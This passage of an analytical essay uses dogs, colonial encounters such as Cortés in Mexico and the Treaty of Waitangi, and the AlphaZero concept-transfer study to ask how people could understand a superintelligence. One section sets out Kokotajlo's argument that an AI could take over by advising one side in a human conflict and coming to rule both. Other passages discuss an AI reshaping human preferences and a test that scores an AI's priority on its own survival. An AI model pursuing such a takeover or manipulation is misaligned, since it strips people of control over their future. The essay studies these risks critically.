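| Mongolia | 70% | 48% |
| Peru | 68% | 43% |
| Madagascar | 67% | 65% |
| Vanuatu | 59% | 82% |

The owners did better than chance in every country, and those in Vanuatu did best. Bräuer and colleagues attribute the Vanuatu result to hunting. Hunters there depend on their dogs to find wild pigs in dense forest, so they have a strong reason to learn what a dog's behaviour means. The dogs behaved much the same everywhere. The differences between countries in following a point were not statistically significant, though only eight dogs in Peru had valid trials.

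How well a weaker party's messages get through depends partly on how much the stronger party wants to know. The dogs in Vanuatu did not need a larger vocabulary than those in Peru to be understood, because their owners were already paying attention.

Guide dogs can even overrule a person. A guide dog first learns to walk forward on command. Trainers then give the same command when a car is approaching or there is a drop ahead, and reward the dog for staying still. They call this intelligent disobedience. The dog does not know where its blind handler is going or why, but it can see the car and the handler cannot. It can therefore refuse an instruction for a good reason, which meets part of the test for a bridge given earlier.

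Such a refusal works only because the handler has agreed to respect it. When a pet dog refuses to go into the vet's office, its owner carries it in, because the owner assumes, usually correctly, that the dog knows nothing relevant that the owner has missed. People might likewise keep some power to refuse a superintelligence if it accepted that they could see things it could not.

### Why the vet, and why the move?

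Dogs and people partly understand each other's attention, requests and moods. A dog can tell what a person wants it to look at, and it can ask for a walk. In Bräuer and colleagues' study, when dogs met a strange object that might be dangerous, they took their owners' emotional reactions into account. These abilities let a dog predict much of what will happen in the next few minutes.

Every word in these experiments was a name, an action or a familiar event, and nobody has shown that a dog can understand a reason for something months away. Some owners put words such as "tomorrow" and "later" on their soundboards, but Bastos and colleagues did not test these because they thought dogs were more likely to learn words for routine events.

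A dog can learn that a certain street leads to the smell of the vet's office and then to a needle, and it may hide when its owner picks up the lead at an unusual time. It can predict the needle without knowing what the needle is for. When a family moves house, the dog sees boxes and then a new place, but it doesn't understand the job offer or rent increase that may have prompted the move.

Dogs understand breeding least of all, though it is probably the most important thing people do to them. People decide which dogs will have puppies, and these decisions change how dogs look and behave, but over too many generations for any dog to see the change.

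No experiment proves that a dog could never learn such reasons, but even Chaser, after three years of intensive training, had learned only the names of things and what to do with them. Dogs are therefore the clearest case of what an Outside Context Problem with a stronger mind might be like from day to day. The weaker mind finds much of what the stronger one does familiar and easy to predict, but it cannot make sense of the decisions that shape its own life.

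### How dogs live

Dogs descend from wolves, which could kill a person. People changed them by keeping and breeding the animals they liked, although the wolves may have approached people first. Leo Kim points out in *AI the animal* that even dogs' faces changed, so they can show expressions their wild ancestors could not. Dogs and people now feel affection for each other, and friendly contact raises levels of oxytocin, a hormone connected with bonding, in both.

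Bräuer and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of the world's dogs live differently from dogs in Western countries. Some belong to a household but roam freely, and others are strays that scavenge for food. Strays have more freedom than pets and much less protection from cars, disease and people who want to get rid of them.

A pet dog in the West can live very well. It may have a warm home, regular meals, vaccinations and someone who mourns it when it dies. But people have bred pugs and French bulldogs for flat faces, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe. Most of their owners love them. The harm comes from what people find attractive in a dog, and the dog has no way to object. A superintelligence could similarly be fond of people and still change them in ways that harm them.

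Pets also lose their homes when an owner falls ill, runs out of money or moves to a flat that does not allow animals. Shelters in the United States kill hundreds of thousands of dogs a year, many of them healthy, because there is not enough space or nobody wants them. The dogs in these shelters understand people as well as they did when they had homes, but their owners could no longer keep them or no longer wanted to.

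### Usefulness and affection

Bräuer and colleagues used a questionnaire to score each dog's relationship with its owner. The score was not significantly related to whether the dog obeyed a call, followed a point, showed its owner where food was or looked at people when a problem was impossible to solve. Dogs with higher scores were more likely to approach a strange object together with their owners, but this may have more to do with trust than with understanding. This suggests that a dog's welfare does not depend on how well it understands people, since if it did, the dogs that understood most should have the closest relationships with their owners.

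Usefulness seems to matter more. Owners in the Peruvian community, where hunters sometimes go out without dogs, rated their relationships with their dogs lowest and were the most likely to say they sometimes regretted having a dog. Relationships were closer in Vanuatu and Madagascar, where dogs are crucial to hunting in dense forest. Bräuer and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of 124 societies, which found that people who keep dogs for hunting are more likely to treat them as persons, for example by naming or mourning them.

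This evidence is limited because both studies compare societies that differ in many other ways. German hunters also sometimes leave their dogs at home, yet they rated their relationships with them higher than the Peruvians did. Usefulness also depends on some understanding, because a dog that could not follow a hunter or signal to one would be little help.

But a dog can be useful to people without understanding why they hunt, or anything else about their plans. Many pets are not useful at all, and do well because people enjoy their company. Pigs are also clever, and people keep them mainly for meat. In all these cases, what people want from an animal best explains how they treat it, and how much it understands of their reasons makes little difference.

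### Pets, wolves and shepherds

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, told *Omni* magazine in 1987 that he could imagine a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to people, and that he was rooting for the machines. The comparison leaves open whether the robots would be kind, since dogs have had both kind and cruel owners.

Trevor Klee develops the comparison in an essay about his dog, Jasper, who lives in a flat in Boston. Jasper cannot open a door, work a tap or get at his own food. He stands crying outside a room that has only a curtain across the entrance. Klee thinks Jasper has a good life but finds his uselessness somewhat sad, because nothing he does helps to run the world he lives in. Becoming cleverer or stronger would not give him a larger part in it. Klee fears that by 2095 his own children may live this way, with AI meeting all their needs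 in a world they cannot understand.

Klee's worry is about having no purpose, which is different from being treated badly. The hunting dogs in Vanuatu suggest that a dog can have one problem without the other. They probably understand human affairs no better than Jasper does, but people depend on them because a good nose is very useful in a forest. Jasper's nose is as good as ever, but nobody needs it in a flat. People would be like the hunting dogs rather than Jasper only if a superintelligence needed something that people were better placed to provide. Conitzer suggests that people could tell it what human experience is like, though that might not keep many of them busy.

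In *From HAL to Pal*, Watson reverses the roles, making the AI the dog, and reaches a hopeful conclusion. Watson argues that a gentle golden retriever that suddenly became as intelligent as a person would probably still mean well. Early humans turned dangerous wolves into loyal companions, so people might start with an AI of modest ability, give it something like a dog's emotions, and keep it friendly as it becomes more capable.

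The history of wolves gives only weak support to this plan. People tamed an animal less intelligent than they were, and it stayed that way. Nobody has seen what a retriever with human intelligence would do. It might discover new ways to get what it wants, as the smile-seeking AI in Arbital's example does. Breeders could also learn from their mistakes, killing a tame wolf that bit someone and breeding from another, but people may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

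*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test" of whether an AI relates to weaker agents as people relate to animals. People care for animals, control them, use them and justify doing so, often all at once. In one example, a household robot earns rewards for keeping a home clean and efficient. It shares the home with a simple vacuum cleaner, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. Researchers would watch whether the household robot helps the others, restricts them or shuts them off, and whether it can explain why.

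The paper scores four things from 0 to 1: using the weaker agents (I), controlling them (C), caring for them without any benefit to itself (K), and giving priority to its own survival (P). To pass, an AI needs

I, C and P well above 0.5, and α < K < β,

where α and β are limits on how much it cares. An AI that cared for weaker agents without limit and never used them would fail. Yet Bouneffouf and colleagues also expect an AI that passes to see the moral danger of "domesticating" humans and to avoid it. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the score does not include moral reasoning, which the paper elsewhere calls crucial. A high score would be better evidence that an AI was dangerous than that it was safe. The paper is more useful as a reminder that powerful beings can be kind to some weaker ones and exploit others. The same people love their dogs and eat pigs.

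### A mother instead of an owner

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, prefers to compare people and AI to a baby and its mother. *On Geoffrey Hinton, Donna Haraway’s Dog, and the Future of AI* (Piotrowska, 2025) quotes him telling a conference in August 2025 that people might be able to give AI "something like a maternal instinct", and that otherwise "we're toast". Although a baby is less intelligent than its mother, it has a great deal of influence over her. It cannot explain what it needs or force anyone to provide it, but she gets out of bed when it cries.

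Comparing people to children improves on the pet analogy because good parents want their children to become independent, while owners usually want a dog to stay a dog. A child also grows up and understands why it had the injection. People can't be sure they will reach that kind of understanding, which makes the comparison less comforting. If some of a superintelligence's ideas are permanently beyond them, they would remain like babies, whom a good mother overrules whenever she thinks she knows better.

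The instinct itself is harder to create. Mothers care for babies because, over millions of years, animals that looked after their young left more descendants. An AI has no such history, so people would have to create the motive by training and then find out whether they had succeeded. Piotrowska doubts that anyone could easily program care. She prefers the idea of a "companion species", which the theorist Donna Haraway developed partly from training with her dog, Cayenne Pepper. In such a relationship, dogs and people train each other, though neither fully understands the other. Kim also recommends the idea as a way to live with AI while accepting that it is alien. The idea is an attractive description of a good relationship, but it explains little about what would keep the stronger party in one. Cayenne could not have stopped Haraway from ending their training at any time.

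### Where people differ from dogs

These comparisons depend on how much the human position would resemble a dog's. One difference, as with Conitzer's ants, is that people are building the AI. This gives them an opportunity wolves never had to influence the stronger mind's motives before it becomes stronger. They could lose that opportunity if AIs began to design their successors without human help.

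A superintelligence might also shape people. Domestication seems to have made dogs more attracted to humans, so a dog's evident happiness with its owner is partly a product of what people wanted. If an AI gradually changed what people liked, they might become content with an arrangement that earlier generations would have refused. Their contentment would then be poor evidence that the arrangement was good for them.

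Dogs also have an advantage that people would lack with an AI, because dogs and their owners are both mammals and feel fear, affection and pain in similar ways. An owner who hears a dog whimper knows that something is wrong without having studied dogs. An AI might recognise human distress from what it has read without being moved by it.

Dogs and people also had thousands of years to adapt to each other. A badly behaved dog or a careless owner did limited damage, and each generation could do a little better. AI changes far too quickly for such gradual adaptation. A contributor to the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. Most of the adapting would have to come from the AI, or from human laws and habits, which can change faster than human nature.

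People's greatest advantage is language and the foresight it makes possible. Wolves could not ask what staying near the campfire would do to their descendants, but people can ask the same question about AI in advance. They can also write down what they are unwilling to give up and warn one another when something goes wrong. Unlike dogs, they can tell a well-meaning AI in detail what it has misunderstood. But foresight helps only if people act on it while they still have the power to do so.

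### Have people already crossed the threshold?

The pet analogy also assumes that a superintelligence would be above people in the way that people are above dogs. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* opens with a reason to doubt this. People dominate chimpanzees, but that is a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, and they do not rule over leopards, which sometimes kill them. If greater intelligence always brought control, the cleverest animal in every forest should be in charge of it. The argument can be set out as follows:

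1. Among other animals, being somewhat cleverer does not bring control over the rest.
2. Humans therefore probably dominate because they crossed some threshold, and not simply because they are cleverer.
3. The most likely threshold is the ability to build up knowledge over many generations.
4. People have already crossed it, so an AI that is better at this may not be as far above them as they are above animals.

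There is good evidence for the third step. One contributor cites Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which argues that humans succeed more by learning from one another than by solving problems alone. European explorers with large brains and good educations often died where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers did not know how to find or prepare the food. Another contributor quotes the writer David Chapman, who points out that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees.

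If this is right, dogs are a misleading guide to what people could understand. Dogs cannot write down what they learn, so every puppy has to begin again. A person who does not understand an AI's idea can take notes, ask colleagues and leave the problem to the next generation. This argument fits Deutsch's view that people can explain anything that can be explained, but does not depend on that view. People might have crossed one threshold and still face another, and the opening post calls it an open question whether such a divide exists.

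An AI could also leave people behind without crossing a second threshold. One contributor imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. After a few of those days, you would be overwhelmed by everything you had missed. You could have understood each development if you had been awake for it, but you would never have enough time to catch up. People in that position would still be better off than dogs, because they could examine whatever mattered most to them if they knew what to look at and the AI was willing to wait.

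## What happened when societies met powers they had no concepts for

Unlike the first dogs to live with people, human societies that met a much stronger power left accounts of what happened. Several real places resemble Banks's island, where a steamship brings an empire nobody had imagined. The weaker side in these cases usually had more warning than Banks's islanders and learned faster, but it often lost anyway.

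### Mexico, 1519–21

The Mexica, often called the Aztecs, ruled much of central Mexico from the island city of Tenochtitlan. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) reports that their ruler, Moctezuma, had the sea watched from 1517, when a Spanish ship first appeared. After Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, court painters went to the coast to record the number of men, boats and "deer", as the Mexica called horses. Messengers followed the Spanish inland. By the time Cortés reached the city, Moctezuma had heard so many reports of his sermon that he asked him not to repeat it.

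Moctezuma could not find out where the strangers came from. The Mexica had no ships that could have taken them to Spain. One later account describes him asking priests and sages to search their libraries, which contained nothing about such people. Europeans, meanwhile, had been reading printed reports of the New World for years. In July 1520, more than a year before the conquest was complete, the artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Mexica art at an exhibition in Brussels.

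At first, Cortés and the Mexica spoke through two interpreters. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya after a shipwreck, translated between Spanish and Maya. Malintzin, a young enslaved woman who had grown up speaking Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, translated between Maya and Nahuatl. She soon learned Spanish and no longer needed Aguilar. Through his interpreters, Cortés learned which towns resented paying tribute to the Mexica and might help him. Davidson doubted that anyone could check a go-between who translated an otherwise untranslatable language. Neither Cortés nor the Mexica leader could check Malintzin's words directly, but both could compare them with what happened next, such as whether promised food arrived or they were ambushed.

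About 500 Spaniards entered a city of perhaps a quarter of a million people. In 1520 the Mexica drove them out, killing 400 to 600 of them and at least a thousand of their allies from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Mexica. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and took the city after a siege.

Historians disagree about what decided the war. Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest*, attributes the defeat mainly to the goals, organisation and internal divisions of the Indian peoples. Townsend agrees that the Spanish could not have won alone, but thinks their technology explains why they kept their allies. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala made peace. Moctezuma offered a year's tax relief to towns that stayed loyal, but this did little to help a town that expected armoured horsemen to attack. Ships kept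 bringing more men, horses and powder, and towns tended to change sides soon after a ship arrived.

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed many people on both sides, including Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. It came too late to explain how Cortés first entered Tenochtitlan, but it weakened the defenders before he returned. Explanations based on local alliances and Spanish technology are compatible, because local allies did most of the fighting, and Spanish weapons and ships made joining Cortés look safer than opposing him.

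The Mexica quickly understood what the Spanish weapons did. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen and paddled their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim at them. When they captured a cannon, they sank it in the lake because they had neither the powder nor the skill to fire it. They also remembered a Spanish catapult that failed, throwing its stone almost straight up. But they lacked iron, gunpowder, horses and ocean-going ships, and they could not build an industry during a war.

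The Tlaxcalans understood their immediate bargain with Cortés well enough, but they may have had little way of knowing what Spanish rule would mean once the Mexica were gone. The Spanish later broke agreements with their allies and ruled them too.

### Did the Mexica take Cortés for a god?

Townsend argues that after the conquest, people made up the popular story that Moctezuma mistook Cortés for a god. In the story, the Mexica expected Quetzalcoatl to return from the east in 1519, and Moctezuma took Cortés for him and lost the will to resist. If the story were true, it would be the best historical example of a society paralysed by an Outside Context Problem.

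Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god, and his letters are the only surviving documents that an eyewitness certainly wrote at the time. His former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas, was one of the first people to print the claim, in 1552. The main source for the version in which people took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl is the Florentine Codex, which Nahuatl-speaking students compiled under a Spanish friar, Bernardo de Sahagún, from the 1550s. In that book, people also take an explorer who arrived in 1518 for Quetzalcoatl, which undermines the supposed coincidence that Cortés arrived in the year the god was expected. Townsend cites Susan Gillespie, who studied every sixteenth-century text in which the god appears and found that the familiar story did not exist until Sahagún edited the codex in the 1560s.

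The Mexica did apparently call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend thinks the word could also mean a powerful, unpredictable being or a person who played a god in a ceremony. The Mexica normally identified people by their city or role, and the newcomers had no place in that system. One conquistador recalled that Cortés, as a joke, sent a lame, one-eyed musketeer with a scarred face to impress some villagers as a *teotl*. This makes more sense if the villagers expected a sorcerer rather than a god.

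The students who worked on the codex had a reason to believe in omens and a returning god. Their fathers or grandfathers were the city's priests and nobles, whom others might have blamed for failing to foresee the invasion, and a prophecy made the defeat easier to explain.

No Nahuatl accounts survive from the 1520s or 1530s, so Townsend cannot rule out that some people briefly thought the Spaniards were divine. Her argument that Moctezuma was not paralyzed is stronger, because it rests on what he did. He gathered intelligence, offered tribute if the Spaniards would turn back, and apparently tried at least twice to have them killed. He also seems to have understood his position fairly well. Townsend thinks he let them into the city because he knew they won battles in open country, and a battle with heavy losses near the capital could have set off a revolt.

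### Did Hawaiians see Captain Cook as the god Lono?

The evidence from Hawaii is better, but the answer is less clear. The British explorer James Cook arrived off the islands in November 1778 and landed at Kealakekua Bay the following January. According to Times Higher Education, his visit coincided with the Makahiki, a festival of renewal at which the god Lono returned, and he left as it ended. A damaged mast forced him back a few days later, when Lono was supposed to be gone. Hawaiians killed Cook soon afterwards, when he tried to take their king hostage over a stolen boat.

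The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argues that Hawaiians recognised Cook as a form of Lono. His best evidence is that two priests asked the British, just after Cook's death, when Lono would return. Sahlins (1989), in *Captain Cook at Hawaii*, notes that at least two other members of the expedition confirmed Lieutenant King's report of the question, although William Bligh denied it. In 1791 Hawaiians asked the trader James Colnett whether Cook would come back and how long he would be angry with them. They blamed Cook for two volcanic eruptions. By 1806 a visitor had heard that priests carried Cook's bones in a procession every year. American missionaries arrived only in 1820, so they cannot have planted these reports.

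Gananath Obeyesekere, an anthropologist who grew up in Sri Lanka, argued in a 1992 book that Cook's divinity was a European myth related to the one about Cortés. In his view, Hawaiians named Cook after the god Lono without thinking he was Lono, and made him a chief because their king wanted help in a war against the island of Maui. Obeyesekere (1994), in *How to Write a Cook Book*, points out that an important priest was also called Lono, so a crowd that called out the name at a boxing match may have been honouring the priest. He also distrusts the Hawaiian histories that Samuel Kamakau, a Christian convert, compiled more than eighty years after Cook's visit, following epidemics and the end of the old religion. He wants to allow for what he calls practical rationality, the ordinary ability to think literally and choose means to an end.

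Valeri (1994), who had studied Hawaiian ritual, finds no evidence that the king asked Cook for military help, and thinks the officers would have recorded such a request. Valeri also considers "god or chief" a false choice, because Hawaiian gods could be hungry, people could mock them, and a chief could share in a god's nature. The priests' ceremony for Cook combined a king's rite for Kū, a god associated with war, with a rite for feeding Lono. Valeri suspects they devised it to steer a possibly dangerous visitor into a peaceful role.

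The philosopher Ian Hacking, an outsider to the dispute, writes in *Aloha, aloha* that he started out on Obeyesekere's side and ended up convinced that Sahlins was probably right about Cook. The questions about Lono's return are the main reason to agree. Obeyesekere suggests that Hawaiians feared Cook's ghost, but, as Valeri objects, they would hardly have needed British officers to tell them about a ghost.

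Sahlins also concluded that different cultures have different rationalities. Lukes (2012), in *Different cultures, different rationalities?*, prefers Sahlins's method of interpretation to Obeyesekere's but rejects this conclusion. If Valeri is right about the ceremony, anyone can follow the priests' reasoning. They did not know what Cook was, so they used the closest category they had and tried to influence how he would behave. The risk is that the stranger may not behave like others in that category. People who think of an AI as an assistant or a colleague run the same risk.

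### A treaty with two meanings

The British Crown and Māori chiefs in New Zealand agreed to the Treaty of Waitangi but understood its words differently. British officials drafted it in English, had it translated, and read the Māori version to the chiefs on 5 February 1840. Between 43 and 46 chiefs signed the next day, and another 70 signed at two other places within a week.

| | English text | Māori text |
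|---|---|---|
| Article one: what the chiefs gave the Crown | Sovereignty, the supreme power to make and enforce law | *Kāwanatanga*, governorship, from *kāwana*, "governor" |
| Article two: what the chiefs kept | Possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property | *Tino rangatiratanga*, full chiefly authority |

The NZ Herald notes that an 1835 declaration of Māori independence had used *rangatiratanga* to mean independence. A chief who knew that declaration could reasonably have thought the treaty protected independence too.

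The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, concluded in *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) that the chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi had not given up sovereignty. It found that they agreed to let a governor control British subjects, while they kept authority over their own people and land. They expected to work out the details case by case where the two populations mixed.

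A difference in concepts only partly explains this. The chiefs knew what it meant to make and enforce law, and they sought assurances that the governor would be their equal. Britain intended to acquire sovereignty, and its representative, William Hobson, could have explained that to the chiefs in words they would have understood, but he did not. An AI that knew what people took an agreement to mean could mislead them in the same way, even if they were able to understand all its ideas.

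By 1865 settlers outnumbered Māori, and the politician James FitzGerald asked parliament whether Māori were bound by what they had signed or by what Hobson had meant. In practice Hobson's meaning prevailed, because the Crown had more soldiers and a growing settler population. The Crown fought Māori who resisted and confiscated much of their land.

The argument continues. When the Tribunal published its 2014 finding, the minister responsible, Christopher Finlayson, told the NZ Herald there was no question that the Crown has sovereignty. In December 2025, Te Ao Māori News reported a further finding that the Crown had denied northern Māori their *tino rangatiratanga* through the twentieth century by favouring national and local governments led by Pākehā, New Zealanders of European descent.

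In 2026 the Tribunal asked the government to pause a plan to standardise, weaken or repeal references to the Treaty in many laws. The government refused (Te Ao Māori News, *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty Clause Review*, 2026), and by September it had brought forward three new bills on such references (Tukaki, *Mad End-of-Term Tiriti Dash*, 2026). A similar dispute in October concerned school boards' duty to give effect to the Treaty, which the government had removed without consulting Māori (RNZ, *Schools Treaty decision blindsided Māori and Crown should apologise, Waitangi Tribunal says*, 2026).

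More than 170 years later, the chiefs' descendants argued from the Māori text and persuaded an official body. But in most cases that body can only make recommendations to the Crown, which benefited from the misunderstanding.

### Japan after 1853

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy entered the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Two were steamers, which makes this the closest match to Banks's story, but Japan's rulers knew what a steamship was. Dutch traders at Nagasaki had warned them about the expedition the year before, and Japanese scholars had long studied Dutch books. The domain of Saga had used a Dutch manual to build a furnace for casting iron cannon.

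They still could not keep Perry out. Japan signed a treaty in 1854, and further treaties in 1858 gave foreigners their own courts and limited Japan's control of its tariffs. The government that signed them fell in 1868. Its successors sent students and officials abroad, hired foreign engineers and built a modern army and navy. The foreign courts closed in 1899, and in 1905 Japan won a war against Russia.

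Townsend quotes a scholar who suggested that the Mexica might have modernised as Japan did if their last ruler had been luckier, and finds this impossible to believe. The Mexica had about two years, while Japan had about fifty, as well as iron, books and a government that survived long enough to prepare. Cortés also wanted to take the Mexica's country, whereas the foreign powers in Japan mainly wanted trade and were willing to sell it ships and teach it to use them.

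Japan is an encouraging example for people who hope to catch up with a superintelligence, but the foreign powers did not get much harder to understand while Japan studied them. An AI that kept improving itself might get harder to understand as people studied it. Japanese engineers also learned from books that people had written for other people, and a superintelligence's ideas might not come in a form that suits human readers.

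### Precedents for an AI takeover

In 2020 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue that an AI might take over much of the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. His examples were Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each began with a tiny share of the region's people and wealth. Kokotajlo thought they had better technology than their opponents, though not overwhelmingly better, and more experience of this kind of conquest. Spain had already taken the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

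Kokotajlo argued that equipment alone did not explain Cortés's victory, because he doubted that 500 local warriors with the same weapons and training would have conquered Mexico. He inferred that an AI might win through strategy and diplomacy, without any miraculous new weapon. It could advise one side in a human conflict and end up in charge of both, much as the Spanish came to rule their Tlaxcalan allies.

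Critics objected that the conquests were mainly due to disease. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that an empire reduced to a tenth of its strength would still have been far stronger than a few hundred invaders. He first cautioned that such takeovers might need a period of chaos, then withdrew this after reading three histories of the conquests. The caveat seems worth keeping for Peru, where Pizarro arrived just after a civil war. Critics also pointed out that Albuquerque took mainly trading ports, which is far less than conquering India.

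Townsend reports that seven ships brought Cortés men and supplies in mid-1520, and that three more arrived early in 1521. This is a further problem for Kokotajlo's account, which describes the conquests as more or less complete without support from home. Cortés's small army could draw on a much larger society. A rogue AI might have no such support, although it might make up for this by copying itself.

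In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an Aztec who saw the Spanish ships from the shore could have guessed that their builders would be dangerous without being able to imagine a gun. This is another case of Vingean uncertainty. The example makes it plausible that a superintelligence would have weapons nobody has thought of, but it gives no reason to think that it would want to use them, which Yudkowsky and Soares have to show separately.

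Some critics think the book relies too much on such examples. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that the book's title leads readers to expect a great deal of evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes the book for supporting an extraordinary claim with a chain of thought experiments. The Aztec example is a real case, but a single case can only show that something is possible.

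### A selected sample of human encounters

We can't use these cases to estimate how often a stronger newcomer wins, because people mostly remember the encounters that changed history. Kokotajlo, for example, found Albuquerque by looking for a third conqueror to go with Cortés and Pizarro, and a search for successful conquests misses the failed ones.

The New York Review of Books describes one failure involving an interpreter, Paquiquineo. The Spanish sent him to Virginia in 1570 as the official translator for a Jesuit mission, after he had spent four years in Cuba and become a Catholic. Once the ships had left, he led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans and destroyed their settlement. Philip II of Spain then cancelled further exploration of that coast. Paquiquineo knew enough about the Spanish to see when they were weak. His story is much less famous than Malintzin's, but it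 ended better for his people, at least for a time.

The people on both sides of these encounters were human. They wanted food, safety, land and status, and they could learn each other's languages. The Mexica did not yet understand the Spanish in 1519, but some understood them very well a few years later. Such a temporary failure to understand is the weakest of the three senses in which a mind can be beyond understanding, and these histories contain no example of the strongest. They are better evidence about unequal power, because Moctezuma, the chiefs at Waitangi and the Japanese officials who met Perry all understood a good deal about the foreigners they faced but could not make them leave.

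## Experiments in passing a machine's ideas to people

Historical encounters were all between people, but researchers can now test whether people also learn from machines that work very differently from them. Chess is a good place to start because programs have played better than any person for more than twenty years, and researchers can check whether a player finds a strong move.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

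Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) attempted concept transfer, the extraction of an idea that a machine uses to teach it to a person or another machine. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that a learner can apply to a task.

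They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one had not. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its internal units produce, at each step of these lines. They then looked for a vector v that separates a preferred line from a rejected one, choosing v so that

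‖v‖₁ is as small as possible, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and the rejected line (leaving aside the trivial answer v = 0). The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. Making ‖v‖₁ small, which means keeping the total size of v's components down, favours vectors that involve few of the network's units. If the point of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality runs the other way.

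The method also works on ideas that chess players already have names for. Schut and colleagues built vectors for a standard set of strategic themes, and the inequality held in 92 per cent of the cases they had kept back for testing. For concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program, it held in 76 per cent.

Many of the vectors from AlphaZero's own games were useless for teaching, for example because they applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues used an early version of AlphaZero as a student. It chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the positions. They trained it on positions that exemplified one concept, then tested it on new positions that exemplified the same concept. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

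The researchers then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They compared the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those for the same number from human games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. A concept counted as new if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The measure is indirect because it depends on how AlphaZero encodes human games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that those games don't contain.

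Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The published scores do not identify the players. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and the number of puzzles.

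| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, to g5, and retreats to e3 only after Black advances a pawn to drive it away. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, so the detour is not the waste of time it seems. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing the analysis, and solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

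One player did not learn another concept, which involves playing for space while behind in material. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in a different puzzle afterwards because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that people may need more examples to learn this concept.

The study is small. Together, the players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. The study had no control group, so players might have improved as much by spending the same time on ordinary human commentary. The later puzzles may also have been easier. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

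Schut and colleagues taught the concepts with puzzles instead of explaining them in words, because they think that communicating such knowledge may require a new language. They could say which familiar ideas a concept was related to. The one behind the bishop move, for instance, was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But a grandmaster who has learned it may be able to pass it on only by showing a pupil similar positions. Cappelen and Dever thought people might acquire alien content in much the same way, by seeing enough examples.

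These concepts may not have been very alien, however. Many combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of thumb. Chess players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, which saves them from examining every move. AlphaZero never learned these rules of thumb and sometimes leaves its king in the centre. Schut and colleagues suspect that this accounts for much of the difference in play. If so, the grandmasters already had most of the necessary concepts and needed to learn when to apply them.

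The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman program's ideas that they do not yet understand. It is poor evidence about the program's hardest ideas, because the first filter kept only concepts that a network could learn from examples. A concept that failed the filter is not necessarily incomprehensible, since a vector may fail because it applies to only one position and so gives no one anything to learn.

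### How professional Go changed

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They had a superhuman program estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program preferred. The smaller the difference between the two estimates, the better they judged the human move to be.

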